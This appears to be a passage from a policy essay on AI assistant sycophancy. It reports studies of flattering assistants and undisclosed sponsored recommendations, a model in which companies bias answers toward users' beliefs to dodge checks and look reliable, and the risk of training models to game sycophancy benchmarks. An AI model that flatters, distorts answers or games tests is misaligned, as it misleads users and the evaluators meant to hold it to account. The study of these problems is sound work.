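A user would have had trouble noticing that a recommendation was sponsored. GPT-5.1 left this out 89% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Opus, which favoured the sponsors least of the models in the table, left it out 98% of the time.

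## Can users tell an honest assistant from an agreeable one?

Users can reward an honest assistant only if they can recognise one. Gushing praise is easy to spot, but a slightly biased estimate or a one-sided view of a quarrel is harder to notice and does more harm.

### How users notice sycophancy

Carro ran an early experiment on this in 2024. A hundred people guessed the answers to three factual questions, such as which month Napoleon died in. Half were given ordinary ChatGPT and half a version instructed to agree with them. After guessing, they had to consult their assistant on the first question but could choose whether to use it on the other two. Of the 50 people with ordinary ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed its answers on all three questions, compared with 29 of the 50 with the agreeable version.

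People seem to have noticed the agreement itself, not only the errors it led to. Sixteen of those 29 never learned the correct answers, yet 15 of the 16 said the assistant was unreliable, and 12 said this was because it tended to agree with them. They followed its answers anyway, so noticing sycophancy doesn't always change what people do.

Carro's version was far more blatantly sycophantic than a commercial assistant, and few people are attached to their guesses about Napoleon. When Conlon and Schwardmann made a chatbot more sycophantic in subtler ways, users were almost as willing to use it again.

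In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied how people notice sycophancy in ordinary use. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many users recognised sycophancy by its stock phrases, such as praise for the question before every answer. Others tested for it. One person building a startup proposed obviously flawed ideas, and ChatGPT endorsed them all. Some users pretended to be somebody else, asked the same question from a different angle, or put it to Claude, Gemini or a search engine.

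Most of these tests take effort, and the traps work only for people who already know the answer. The startup founder, for example, had to know an idea was bad to plant it as a test. Comparing two assistants doesn't require that knowledge, but every model in Conlon and Schwardmann's survey leaned towards the user's view, so two assistants that agree with a user may share that fault.

About 8% of the discussions concerned custom instructions meant to reduce sycophancy. One user advised asking ChatGPT about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas in general, without mentioning a suspected allergy, so that the question didn't reveal which answer the user wanted. Some users who noticed sycophancy switched to another assistant or stopped discussing personal matters with AI. Others learned to skip the compliments, which avoids the annoyance but leaves any bias in the rest of the answer.

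Not everyone who noticed sycophancy disliked it. Noshin and colleagues estimate that 10% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about it and 9% expressed serious concern, based on rough keyword counts. The study can't measure how many people never notice sycophancy, because those people don't post about it.

### How checking can encourage sycophancy

Users who can't judge an answer by reading it can sometimes look it up. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) show that how people choose which answers to look up can give a company a reason to make its assistant sycophantic, even if nobody rewards agreement.

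In their mathematical model, a user has a belief about some quantity, such as the value of her house, and has made it known to the assistant. The assistant also has some evidence, and its honest answer lies between the two:

honest answer = belief + β × (evidence − belief)

β lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the evidence is more reliable. The company advertises a high β, perhaps because its model is very good at mathematics, but the true β for house prices may be much lower, and the user doesn't know whether it is. The company wants her to think the assistant is as good as advertised, since she will eventually leave if she concludes it isn't. It therefore decides in advance how the assistant will turn its honest estimates into answers. The user sees an answer, may check it against the truth, and revises her opinion of the assistant.

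Suppose the owner believes her house is worth $400,000, while the assistant's evidence points to $300,000. The company advertises a β of 0.97, so she would expect an honest answer of $303,000. But the true β is 0.3, so the honest answer is $370,000. An unreliable assistant's honest answers stay close to what users already believe, which makes it look unreliable. If she never checks, the company does best to multiply every departure from her belief by √(0.97/0.3), or about 1.8. The assistant then tells her $346,000, and its answers typically differ from users' beliefs by as much as the advertised assistant's would.

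Checks discourage this because an exaggerated answer tends to land further from the truth. If the user checks the same share a of all answers, the best stretch k solves

1/k − (β_L/β_H) × k = a × β_L/(1 − β_H) × (k − 1)

where β_L is the true reliability and β_H the advertised one. The left side is the gain from looking slightly bolder, and the right side is the extra damage when checks expose the exaggeration.

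| Share of answers checked | Best stretch | What the owner hears |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | $346,000 |
| A quarter | 1.19 | $364,000 |
| All | 1.06 | $368,000 |

Some exaggeration remains even when the user checks everything. The damage grows with the square of the exaggeration, so a very small one does almost no harm but still makes the assistant look a little more reliable.

People are probably more likely to check an answer that surprises them than one they expected, though. On average, any check hurts an unreliable assistant, even an honest one, because its answers are often far from the truth. The company can avoid some checks by moving answers towards what the user already believes.

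This is easiest to see when the advertised reliability is close to perfect. The company then does best to choose the answer that minimises

chance of a check × (v + d²)

where v is the average squared error of an honest answer and d is how far the company has moved the answer. Suppose honest estimates are typically off by $40,000, so that v is 1,600 when we count in thousands of dollars. The owner checks half of the answers that match her belief, and her chance of checking rises by half a percentage point for every $1,000 of surprise.

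| Answer | Chance of a check | v + d² | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| $360,000 | 70% | 1,700 | 1,190 |
| $370,000 (honest) | 65% | 1,600 | 1,040 |
| $377,000 | 61.5% | 1,649 | 1,014 |
| $390,000 | 55% | 2,000 | 1,100 |

The best answer is about $377,000, which is $7,000 closer to the owner's belief than the assistant's own estimate is. In Cheng and Reshidi's fully worked example, with reliabilities of 0.97 and 0.3, the company shifts about 85% of estimates towards the user's belief and exaggerates only the most surprising ones.

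They also prove that truthful answers are never the company's best policy, however the user checks. Because small distortions do the company so little harm, honesty could be best only if the risk of being checked exactly offset the incentive to look bold at every possible answer. No pattern of checking can do that, because the company's gain from giving an answer more often grows without limit as the answer gets further from the user's belief, while the average damage from checking an honest answer is the same for every answer.

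Cheng and Reshidi conclude that more checking does not solve the problem. That seems too pessimistic to me, because the owner who checks everything gets a figure only $2,000 away from the honest one. The practical lesson is to check welcome answers as often as unwelcome ones.

The result assumes that users know the company's policy and draw the right conclusions from each answer, which real users can't do. It also assumes that answers are points on a scale. If only two answers are possible, as in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model of news, an unreliable source can look better by agreeing even when people check at random. Finally, it assumes that the company gains nothing from agreement itself. Companies often do, which would add to the sycophancy.

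The model's most important assumption is that a check can reveal the truth, but nobody can look up whether a user was right to leave a partner. Without checks, the model predicts exaggeration, yet assistants seem especially sycophantic about relationships. Selective checking therefore probably matters more for questions about tax or house prices than for personal advice.

The theory predicts that sycophancy will differ between topics and disappear where an assistant is nearly as reliable as advertised. Cheng and Reshidi cite a finding that models give in more often to users who claim expertise in international law than to those who claim it in elementary mathematics. This fits the prediction, but models may also have higher confidence in their mathematical answers. If the theory is right, a trusted rating of an assistant's reliability on each topic would remove the company's reason to distort,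 because users would already know how reliable the assistant was, which the distortion was meant to hide.

### Restaurant grades and website seals

Restaurant hygiene grades are the best-known example of a rating that changed what customers bought. Los Angeles County had long inspected its restaurants without showing diners the results. In January 1998, after a television report showed hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, the county began giving each restaurant a grade card, and a growing number of its cities required restaurants to display the card in the window. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, and 80 to 89 earned a B.

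Jin and Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* that before hygiene grades were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene. Once restaurants had to display their grades, revenue rose by 5.7% at those with an A and by about 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. For an average restaurant, an A was worth nearly $15,000 a year. Inspection scores rose by 5.3%. Diners evidently cared about hygiene all along but couldn't act on it, and a seller of honest assistants would hope the same is true of users and honesty.

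Higher scores don't prove that kitchens were cleaner, since inspectors may have become more lenient once a bad grade could drive customers away. Jin and Leslie addressed this by showing that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%. But Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found nearly identical falls in neighbouring counties that had not introduced grades. Southern California was recovering at the time from the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history, which had peaked in 1994.

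In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their original comparison with the rest of California but found no significant difference between Los Angeles and the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) call this unlikely because the fall in illness began years before the grades and appeared across ten counties, and the evidence favours their view. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and scores, so the grades probably influenced diners, but nobody has shown that the grades made the food safer.

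The same could happen with an honesty rating. Customers might move to companies with high scores, and the scores might rise, while the advice people get hardly changes.

The grades at least came from public inspectors who arrived unannounced and used the same scale for everyone. Website seals had none of these advantages. TRUSTe, the best-known seal of the 2000s, was meant to show that a website handled personal data responsibly. Websites paid up to $7,999 a year to TRUSTe, which relied heavily on their own reports about themselves.

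*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared about half a million popular websites using automated tests for spam, spyware and similar problems. Of the sites with TRUSTe's seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. The difference was smaller but remained among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail.

A seal is informative only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. Economists call this adverse selection. Untrustworthy sites gain more from looking safe, and a lax certifier doesn't stop them from getting a seal. TRUSTe had little reason to be stricter, because turning a site away meant losing its fee. It received 3,416 complaints over about three years and concluded that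 none of them required a website to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Edelman was on the advisory board of the company that ran the study's tests. The tests also measured something different from the seal, which concerned privacy and didn't limit how many emails a site could send. But shoppers who saw a seal with "trust" in its name probably took it as a general endorsement, so the tests may have been closer to what they cared about.

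BBBOnLine, a stricter seal run by the Better Business Bureau, did better. It investigated applicants in more detail, and only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy. These numbers are too small to show that its sites were safer than average. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy seals, had a backlog of applicants, and later stopped accepting new ones. Strict certification can therefore be too slow to cover a market, although there are far fewer AI assistants than websites to certify.

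### Could a benchmark serve as a label?

Researchers already measure sycophancy with benchmarks, standard sets of test questions. The methods that Noshin and colleagues list differ considerably. Some use questions with known answers and count how often a user's remark changes a correct reply into a wrong one. ELEPHANT, the test based on Reddit disputes, covers emotional validation, moral endorsement, vague language, vague advice, and acceptance of the user's framing. Cheng and Reshidi report that another benchmark, by Raux and colleagues, scores the substance and tone of answers separately.

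Whoever issues a label would have to combine such results or choose between them, and experts disagree about what counts as sycophancy. The choice could decide which company ranks higher, as Gemini's opposite rankings on two tests show. Restaurant inspectors also have to weigh different problems against each other. In Los Angeles, they deducted 3 points for signs of cockroaches and 5 for food at the wrong temperature. Diners could use the grades without agreeing with those weights, because the same weights applied to every restaurant. Separate grades for facts, feedback on work and personal advice would probably be more useful than one overall grade, because buyers want different things.

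Companies might also train their models to do well on the test, and if the questions are public, they can add similar ones to their training data. A model might learn to keep its answer when a user asks "Are you sure?" but still take the user's side in every quarrel. A model can also score well on some measures without being honest. ELEPHANT's test with two versions of a dispute counts how often a model clears both people, so a model that condemned everyone would get a perfect score. A good test has to include users who are right and penalise a model for disagreeing with them.

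There seems to be no public evidence on whether any company has trained a model to score well on a sycophancy benchmark, but the incentive would be much stronger if scores affected sales. Such training could make a label for passing the benchmark unreliable. Suppose half of all assistants are honest, and that 90% of the honest ones and 60% of the sycophantic ones would pass. If every company applies for the label, a labelled assistant has a 60% chance of being honest, only a little better than the 50% chance from picking at random. If all the makers of sycophantic assistants apply but only half the makers of honest ones do, the chance falls to 43%, and buyers would do better to avoid the label.

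Testers could make it harder for companies to prepare for a test by checking assistants unannounced, as health inspectors do with restaurants. A tester could keep its questions secret, replace them often, and use an ordinary customer's account so that the company can't give it a special version. It would have to repeat the test after each update, because an assistant can change overnight.

If the companies pay for testing and can choose their tester, the tester has the same reason to be lenient as TRUSTe and the pollution auditors in Gujarat had. Academic researchers avoid this problem when they publish results without charging the companies, but they have less reason to keep testing new models. Subscribers could pay for ratings, as investors once paid for credit ratings, though some would copy the results from those who had paid.

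A voluntary label also lets companies with bad scores stay silent. In theory, silence shouldn't help them, because buyers would assume the worst. Companies with the best scores would publish first, the next best would publish to avoid being confused with the rest, and so on down. Restaurant inspections in Los Angeles offer some support for this. Scores rose 3.9% in cities where display was voluntary, almost as much as where it was compulsory, though restaurants may have expected display to become compulsory everywhere. But when Maricopa County in Arizona made grades voluntary in 2011, only 58% of inspections led to a grade posted online, according to *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016).

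### Do the new outside evaluators cover sycophancy?

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outside evaluators more access to their models. Anthropic announced in October that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would get access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic can ask METR to remove some information from its reports but can't veto them. This access might be enough to study sycophancy, but it is unclear whether METR intends to.

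In September, Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge. In November, OpenAI named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessments cover the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Alignment means getting a model to behave as its makers intend, so the assessments could cover sycophancy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the programme falls short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman had suggested.

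Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms for one of the four. Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, reviewing some of the company's internal tests of model behavior. The announcement mentions deception, manipulation and reward hacking (in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly), but not sycophancy. OpenAI promised in 2025 to test for sycophancy before each launch, so Transluce may see those tests, but OpenAI decides what to share.

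The outside tests that OpenAI lists for GPT-5 covered scheming, deception, laboratory planning, hacking and the model's ability to work alone for long periods. These are reasonable priorities for preventing disasters, but a buyer can't use them to judge whether an assistant will be honest about a business plan.

In some ways Transluce is in a better position than TRUSTe was. It takes no payment from OpenAI apart from the use of computers and office space, and it will publish which access requests the company refused. But OpenAI approves the participating staff and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information, and Transluce can publish results only for models OpenAI has released.

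Even if its report covers sycophancy, it will mainly assess how good OpenAI's own tests are. A subscriber choosing between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini needs results for all three on the same test.

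## Could companies agree on common standards?

A company that makes its assistant less flattering may lose users to its rivals, as OpenAI feared after it launched GPT-5. If all the companies made the change together, users couldn't switch to a more flattering assistant. Similar agreements in other industries have had mixed results, and competition law limits what rivals may agree on.

### The coordination problem

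Suppose that companies A and B each choose between an honest default assistant and a more agreeable one. If both choose the honest one, each earns $100 million a month. If only one company chooses the agreeable assistant, it takes $15 million a month in business from its rival. An agreeable assistant costs any company that offers it $5 million a month, through lawsuits and customers who quit after bad advice. These invented figures give the following monthly earnings, in millions of dollars.

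| | B is honest | B is agreeable |
|---|---|---|
| **A is honest** | A 100, B 100 | A 85, B 110 |
| **A is agreeable** | A 110, B 85 | A 95, B 95 |

A and B face what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. A earns $10 million more by being agreeable, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Each therefore ends up with $95 million, although each could earn $100 million if both were honest.

Let s be the business that an agreeable company takes from an honest rival, and c the cost of being agreeable. The dilemma exists only if s > c > 0. If s is less than c, each company does best by being honest whatever its rival does, and nobody needs an agreement. This may already be true of coding assistants. If c is negative, flattery brings in more money even when every company offers it, perhaps because users chat for longer and see more advertisements. The companies would then not want to agree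 on honesty, and only outside pressure could change their minds.

Conlon and Schwardmann found that adding flattery to today's level produced practically no gain in repeat use, so s seems to be about zero for such increases, at least in economic decisions. Companies don't need an agreement to stop an escalation that doesn't benefit them. An agreement could help them reduce flattery below today's level, because users in several experiments liked the less agreeable assistants less, and the first company to move would probably lose some users. But nobody outside the companies has measured c, so it is unclear whether they face a dilemma or all profit from flattery.

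Companies that compete month after month might also keep to an honest default without a formal agreement. Suppose company A cheats by making its assistant more agreeable, and company B does the same for good once it notices. A gains $10 million a month until then and loses $5 million a month afterwards. If A discounts future profits by 1% a month, cheating pays only if B takes more than about 40 months to notice. At 5% a month, the threshold falls to about eight months. AI companies can test each other's products daily, so they should notice a change quickly. Interpreting the change is harder, because every new model differs from the last in many ways and B can't be sure that a friendlier tone is a breach.

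### Promises without penalties

The American chemical industry needed to repair its reputation in the 1980s. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the public blamed chemical companies in general. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 its trade association launched Responsible Care, which committed about 180 member companies to ten principles and more than 100 management practices. Members had to keep reducing waste, but each chose its own target and graded its own progress. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

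King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of the programme's members and non-members. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to belong. Between 1990 and 1996, members cut their emissions no faster than non-members, and possibly more slowly. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half, but the rate of improvement rose mainly among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that critics may have turned their attention to those companies.

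The evidence that members improved more slowly is weak, because it disappears once the analysis allows for fixed differences between companies. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully. Still, none of the tests showed that the programme made its members improve faster.

America's nuclear operators also regulated themselves, apparently with more success. Their association twice gave its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King later argued in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government action, and often have third parties check compliance. Regulation also protected the nuclear operators from much of the competition, an advantage that AI companies lack.

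### A contract that unions can enforce

The Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in April 2013, killing at least 1,138 people, and clothing brands responded with a much stronger agreement called the Accord. It is a legally binding contract between the brands and two global unions that provides for factory inspections, repairs, safety training and a way for workers to complain. The International Accord, which runs the current version, says 300 brands have now signed.

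The unions can take a brand to arbitration if it breaks the contract. IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* reports that brands paid more than $2.3 million to settle such cases, and that the money went towards repairs. (IndustriALL is one of the two unions.)

By June 30, 2026, inspectors had found 156,325 hazards in 1,773 Bangladeshi factories and confirmed that 81% of the hazards had been corrected, according to the RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026). Factories had corrected little more than half of the problems with some fire-safety equipment and only 13% of those with boilers, though regular follow-up visits for boilers had begun just a year earlier. After a fatal factory explosion in September 2026, the International Accord acknowledged in its *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* that hundreds of factories still hadn't finished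 their repairs. The agreement covering Bangladesh runs out at the end of 2026, and the brands and unions are preparing to negotiate a new one.

These figures can't show how many repairs the factories would have made anyway. Research summarised by VoxEU found that international pressure after Rana Plaza improved working conditions but may have reduced women's wages and job security. That result covers all the reforms of the period, not just the Accord.

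AI companies could sign a similar contract with consumer organisations, which would choose the testers and could demand arbitration when an assistant failed. A breach would be harder to prove than a locked fire exit, which an inspector can see, because experts disagree about whether softened criticism is sycophantic.

### The Chicken of Tomorrow

Dutch supermarkets, poultry farmers and meat processors planned an agreement in 2013 that came close to solving the dilemma in the payoff table. Public anger about factory farming was growing, but if only one supermarket replaced its cheapest chicken, it could lose customers who shopped on price. The companies therefore agreed that the supermarkets would all replace it with the "Chicken of Tomorrow". *Animal welfare, consumer welfare, and competition law* (Bos, van den Belt and Feindt, 2018) describes the aim as getting all fresh chicken sold to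 meet the new standard by 2020.

The improvements were modest. Farmers would use a slower-growing breed and keep 19 birds per square metre instead of 21. The birds would live about a week longer, with a more natural cycle of day and night, and farmers would use fewer antibiotics.

Supermarkets sold 95% of the chicken that Dutch consumers bought, so the plan would have removed ordinary chicken from almost the whole market. The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) had to decide whether consumers would gain enough to justify this. Its economists surveyed 1,603 people, who chose repeatedly between chicken products that differed in price and in how the birds had lived. The answers implied that people would pay an extra 68 cents a kilo for better treatment of the birds and 14 cents for the environmental measures. The total of 82 cents was little more than half the extra cost, which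 the economists estimated at €1.46.

In January 2015 the authority objected. ACM's *Industry-wide arrangements for the so-called Chicken of Tomorrow restrict competition* argues that consumers would be worse off on balance and that supermarkets didn't need to agree to remove other chicken from their shelves in order to sell better chicken. The companies dropped the plan.

Critics attacked both parts of this reasoning. *Valuing Sustainability?* (van der Veer, 2015) pointed out that the better chicken already on sale was a niche product for shoppers who cared less about price. Its existence didn't prove that one supermarket could safely replace its cheapest chicken if its competitors didn't. A poll reported in NL Times' *Survey* (2015) found that 65% of Dutch people supported the agreement, though an environmental group had commissioned the poll.

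The willingness-to-pay figures are also somewhat suspect. In the same survey, people appeared willing to pay an extra €11.99 a kilo for free-range chicken with one star from the Better Life label, which the Dutch animal protection society runs. That is hard to believe, since most shoppers were buying the cheapest chicken. If hypothetical bias also inflated the 82 cents, the agreement was an even worse deal for consumers than the authority thought.

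Another objection is that people's willingness to pay can change when others change what they buy. *Sustainability Agreements and Social Norms* (Inderst, Rhiel and Thomas, 2022) reanalysed the authority's survey, which had told people whether many or few others bought each product. People were more willing to choose the less humane chicken when they thought it was the common choice. An agreement that made more humane chicken normal might therefore have raised what people would pay for it.

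Inderst and colleagues expect this effect to be weaker for features that are directly useful to the buyer, as honesty mostly is. But a joint change could also make it easier for users to adjust to honest assistants. Users who have learned to discount flattery will find an honest answer too harsh, and many now use two assistants. If every assistant became honest at about the same time, users would have to adjust only once.

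Later events favour the authority. By July 2017 every Dutch supermarket chain had its own version of the Chicken of Tomorrow, and Albert Heijn's made up 76% of its chicken sales. ACM's *Dutch supermarkets offer chicken meat that is more sustainable* reports that when the authority looked again in 2020, virtually all the chicken on sale exceeded the standard in the abandoned agreement. The market share of chicken with independent labels nearly doubled between 2014 and 2018. In 2021, supermarkets pledged to reach the Better Life standard by 2023, according to FoodNavigator's *Chicken sold in Dutch supermarkets to lead a ‘better life’ by 2023* (2021).

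Wageningen University & Research attributes this improvement more to retailers' rivalry over their public image than to consumer demand. The campaign group Wakker Dier had been shaming supermarkets that sold cheap chicken, and Bos and colleagues think the failed agreement helped by giving the chains a shared idea of what better chicken meant. The pressure didn't extend to exports. About two-thirds of Dutch pork and chicken production goes to caterers or, mostly, abroad, and most of those animals are still raised to only the legal minimum welfare standards.

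The chicken case is encouraging for labels and campaigns, but less so for honest assistants. Chicken from a slower-growing bird is no less pleasant to eat, and no supermarket could win customers by offering crueller chicken at the same price. An honest assistant may be less pleasant to use than an agreeable one, so a competitor could win users by offering a more agreeable assistant.

### Do agreements raise or lower standards?

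The Dutch authority worried about what the agreement would cost consumers. Economists have since argued that such agreements can also reduce the good conduct they are supposed to promote. Schinkel and Spiegel (2017), in *Can collusion promote sustainable consumption and production?*, model two companies that first decide how much to invest in making their products sustainable and then decide how much to sell. Customers will pay more for a more sustainable product. When the companies compete throughout, each invests

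v = 4A / (r(2 − γ)(2 + γ)² − 4)

where A is the size of the market, r is how quickly the cost of improvement rises, and γ is how similar the two products are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If they agree on the level of sustainability but still compete for sales, each invests

v = 2A / (r(2 + γ)² − 2).

With A = 100, r = 2 and γ = 0.5, investment is 27.1 under competition and 19.0 under the agreement. A company that improves its product benefits partly by taking its rival's customers. Two companies that decide together gain nothing from this, so they save money by improving less. Investment is higher than under competition only in a cartel that fixes output but leaves sustainability to competition, where it reaches 33.3. The companies then earn more on each sale and compete harder to attract buyers, but customers usually end up worse off. Schinkel and Treuren's *Corporate social responsibility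 by joint agreement* (2024) extends the main result to companies that care about good conduct for its own sake.

However, an agreement can raise investment if one company's investment also makes customers willing to pay more for its rival's product. In the example, this happens once the rival gets more than a quarter of the effect. Something similar may be true of AI if users judge every assistant's honesty by what they have heard about AI in general.

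The model also assumes that customers like what the companies are investing in. Where users prefer flattery, v could stand for flattery instead, and the same mathematics implies that companies setting it jointly would choose less of it than competitors would. Schinkel and Spiegel don't discuss this case, but it suggests that an agreement between companies is most useful for personal advice, where users reward assistants that agree with them, and could do harm in coding, where companies already have a reason to compete on honesty.

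Companies have used secret agreements to hold standards down. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Schinkel and Treuren, writing in ProMarket while the Commission was still investigating, cited the case as a reason to distrust companies that ask for permission to cooperate. To avoid this problem, an honesty standard would need to be a minimum that any company could exceed.

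### What competition law allows

European Union law bans agreements that restrict competition unless they bring some improvement, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary and leave enough competition. In 1999 the Commission allowed washing-machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models, partly because buyers would recover the higher price through lower electricity bills. Honest assistants are more like the washing machines than the chicken, since most of the benefit goes to the buyer.

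An authority's decision depends largely on how it measures that benefit. In the café example, honesty brought the user $7 a month, but a user who gave later benefits a third of their proper weight would pay $1 to avoid it. An authority that relied on what such users choose would block the agreement, while one that counted the results of the advice would approve it. The case for approval would be stronger if the authority also counted the partner's $4. The Dutch authority proposed in 2020 to count some benefits to people other than buyers. Under the Commission's narrower 2023 guidelines, such benefits count only if the people who receive them largely overlap with the buyers.

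Those guidelines also describe sustainability standards that are unlikely to break the law. Any competitor must be able to join, nobody may be forced to, and members must be free to exceed the standard. The standard must also either avoid a significant rise in price or fall in quality, or cover no more than 20% of the market. The leading AI companies together have far more than 20%, so they would have to meet the condition on price and quality. Honesty might not count as sustainability, but the same features would help under the ordinary rules on technical standards. It would also help to agree only on the default, because users could still switch to a more agreeable style, whereas the Dutch supermarkets had planned to remove the alternative from sale.

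The UK Competition and Markets Authority's 2023 Green Agreements Guidance gives special treatment to environmental agreements, and the most generous treatment to those on climate change. An agreement between AI companies on honesty would therefore fall under the ordinary competition rules.

American law is less favourable to such agreements. Schinkel and Spiegel note that US agencies consider only the effects on competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a rule among professional engineers not to bid against each other on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that this was no defence. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they agreed to limit flattery on the grounds that competition makes advice worse. Their legal risk would be lower if they developed a shared test and each decided separately what to do about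 the results.

### What AI companies have promised

No public agreement between AI companies limits sycophancy, but some companies have made individual promises. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, includes a section against sycophancy. Under these rules, the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrased the question, and the assistant shouldn't change its position just to agree. When users ask for criticism of their work, the assistant should be a firm sounding board rather than "a sponge that doles out praise".

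In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a long description of the character and values it wants the model to have. In the document, the company asks Claude not to flatter people or try to make them dependent on it, and rules out even white lies, such as claiming to love a disappointing present. Claude may still choose what to emphasise and put bad news kindly.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, is mainly about keeping humans in control. According to THE Journal, Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

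Some of the promises by OpenAI and Anthropic are specific enough to check.

| Promise | Company | Could an outsider test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts don't depend on how the user asks | OpenAI | Yes, by asking the same question with and without a hint of the user's view |
| No white lies | Anthropic | Partly, by presenting the same poem as the user's own and as a stranger's |
| Sycophancy tests before each launch, with power to block it | OpenAI | Only with access to the company's results |
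| Firm feedback instead of praise | OpenAI | Only after someone defines "firm" |
| Engaging only in the way a trusted, caring person is | Anthropic | No |

Even the first promise lacks a pass mark. In a testable version, the company might promise that its assistant will change its factual answer in no more than 2% of 1,000 such pairs. Without a figure, a company can keep improving, or claim to, and never break the promise. Responsible Care had the same weakness, and its members assessed themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic can also rewrite their rules at any time.

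A promise of honesty is easiest to test on factual questions, but users are most at risk of flattery when they ask about their own conduct. Paired questions can work there too. ELEPHANT, for example, uses two versions of each dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic could each publish results on the same disputes without agreeing on how either assistant should behave.

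## What could the law require?

No law in the United States or the European Union yet requires a company's AI assistant to tell an adult that a plan is bad. Legislators have focused on children, companion apps and suicide. Whether they should go further depends on what goes wrong when users choose for themselves, because different problems need different rules.

### Grounds for stepping in

In the café example, the user's partner gained $4 a month from honesty but had no say in the choice of assistant. The textbook remedy for such an externality is a charge equal to the harm. If agreeable assistants carried a $4 monthly charge, a user who would pay only $1 to avoid honesty would choose the honest assistant. But nobody can work out such a charge from real conversations, so in practice the argument supports minimum standards for topics where other people get hurt, such as quarrels at home.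 It gives no reason to regulate comments on a spreadsheet.

If users can't tell honest advice from flattery, a government can take milder measures than a ban, such as requiring tests, publishing the results or punishing false claims. This problem doesn't justify banning an openly agreeable assistant, because its users know what they are getting. Information won't help everyone, though. The Biden voters described earlier recognised that a left-slanted newsletter was less accurate, and nearly as many signed up anyway.

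Users' predictable mistakes are a more controversial reason for regulation. The user who gives later benefits a third of their proper weight loses $7 a month by choosing flattery, and a label doesn't make that user more patient. Making honesty the default might help, but officials would have to claim that they know users' interests better than users do when they choose. The people who gave up money to keep limits on their own phone use support that claim somewhat, since they evidently distrusted their own later choices.

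Opponents of a law against sycophancy have good arguments. Someone whose mother has just died may want comfort, not an assessment of how they handled the funeral, and a strict rule would deny them that comfort. Sycophancy may also do little harm in everyday decisions. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people made smaller errors with an ordinary, mildly sycophantic chatbot than with no help. And a statute could keep a poor definition in force for years, when experts barely agree on which behaviours are sycophantic and companies replace their models every few months.

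These objections are good reasons not to regulate every compliment an AI assistant gives, but they are weaker where advice affects other people or where a single mistake is serious and hard to reverse.

### The law in December 2026

| Law | Status | Main target | Does it reach ordinary flattery of adults? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US consumer-protection law | In force | Deceptive and unfair business practices | Only if the company misleads buyers or the injury is substantial |
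| California and New York companion laws | In force | Self-harm, and bots that pass for human | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force | Manipulation that causes significant harm | Rarely |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposed | Emotional dependence in minors | No |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed | Manipulative and addictive design | Possibly |
| China's rules on human-like AI | In force | Emotional dependence and related risks | Mainly in companion services |

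**United States.** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against practices likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions about a product. This standard applies more readily to a company's claims about its assistant than to what the assistant tells users about themselves or their work. If a company advertises candid feedback but its assistant flatters users, the FTC has a fairly ordinary case. In 2024 it acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. But when an assistant calls a weak business plan brilliant, the company can respond that the praise was an opinion and that it warns users about mistakes.

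The FTC can also act against unfair practices, even when they involve no false statement. It has to show a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. A death after months of encouragement from a chatbot might meet that test, but excessive praise for a poem wouldn't.

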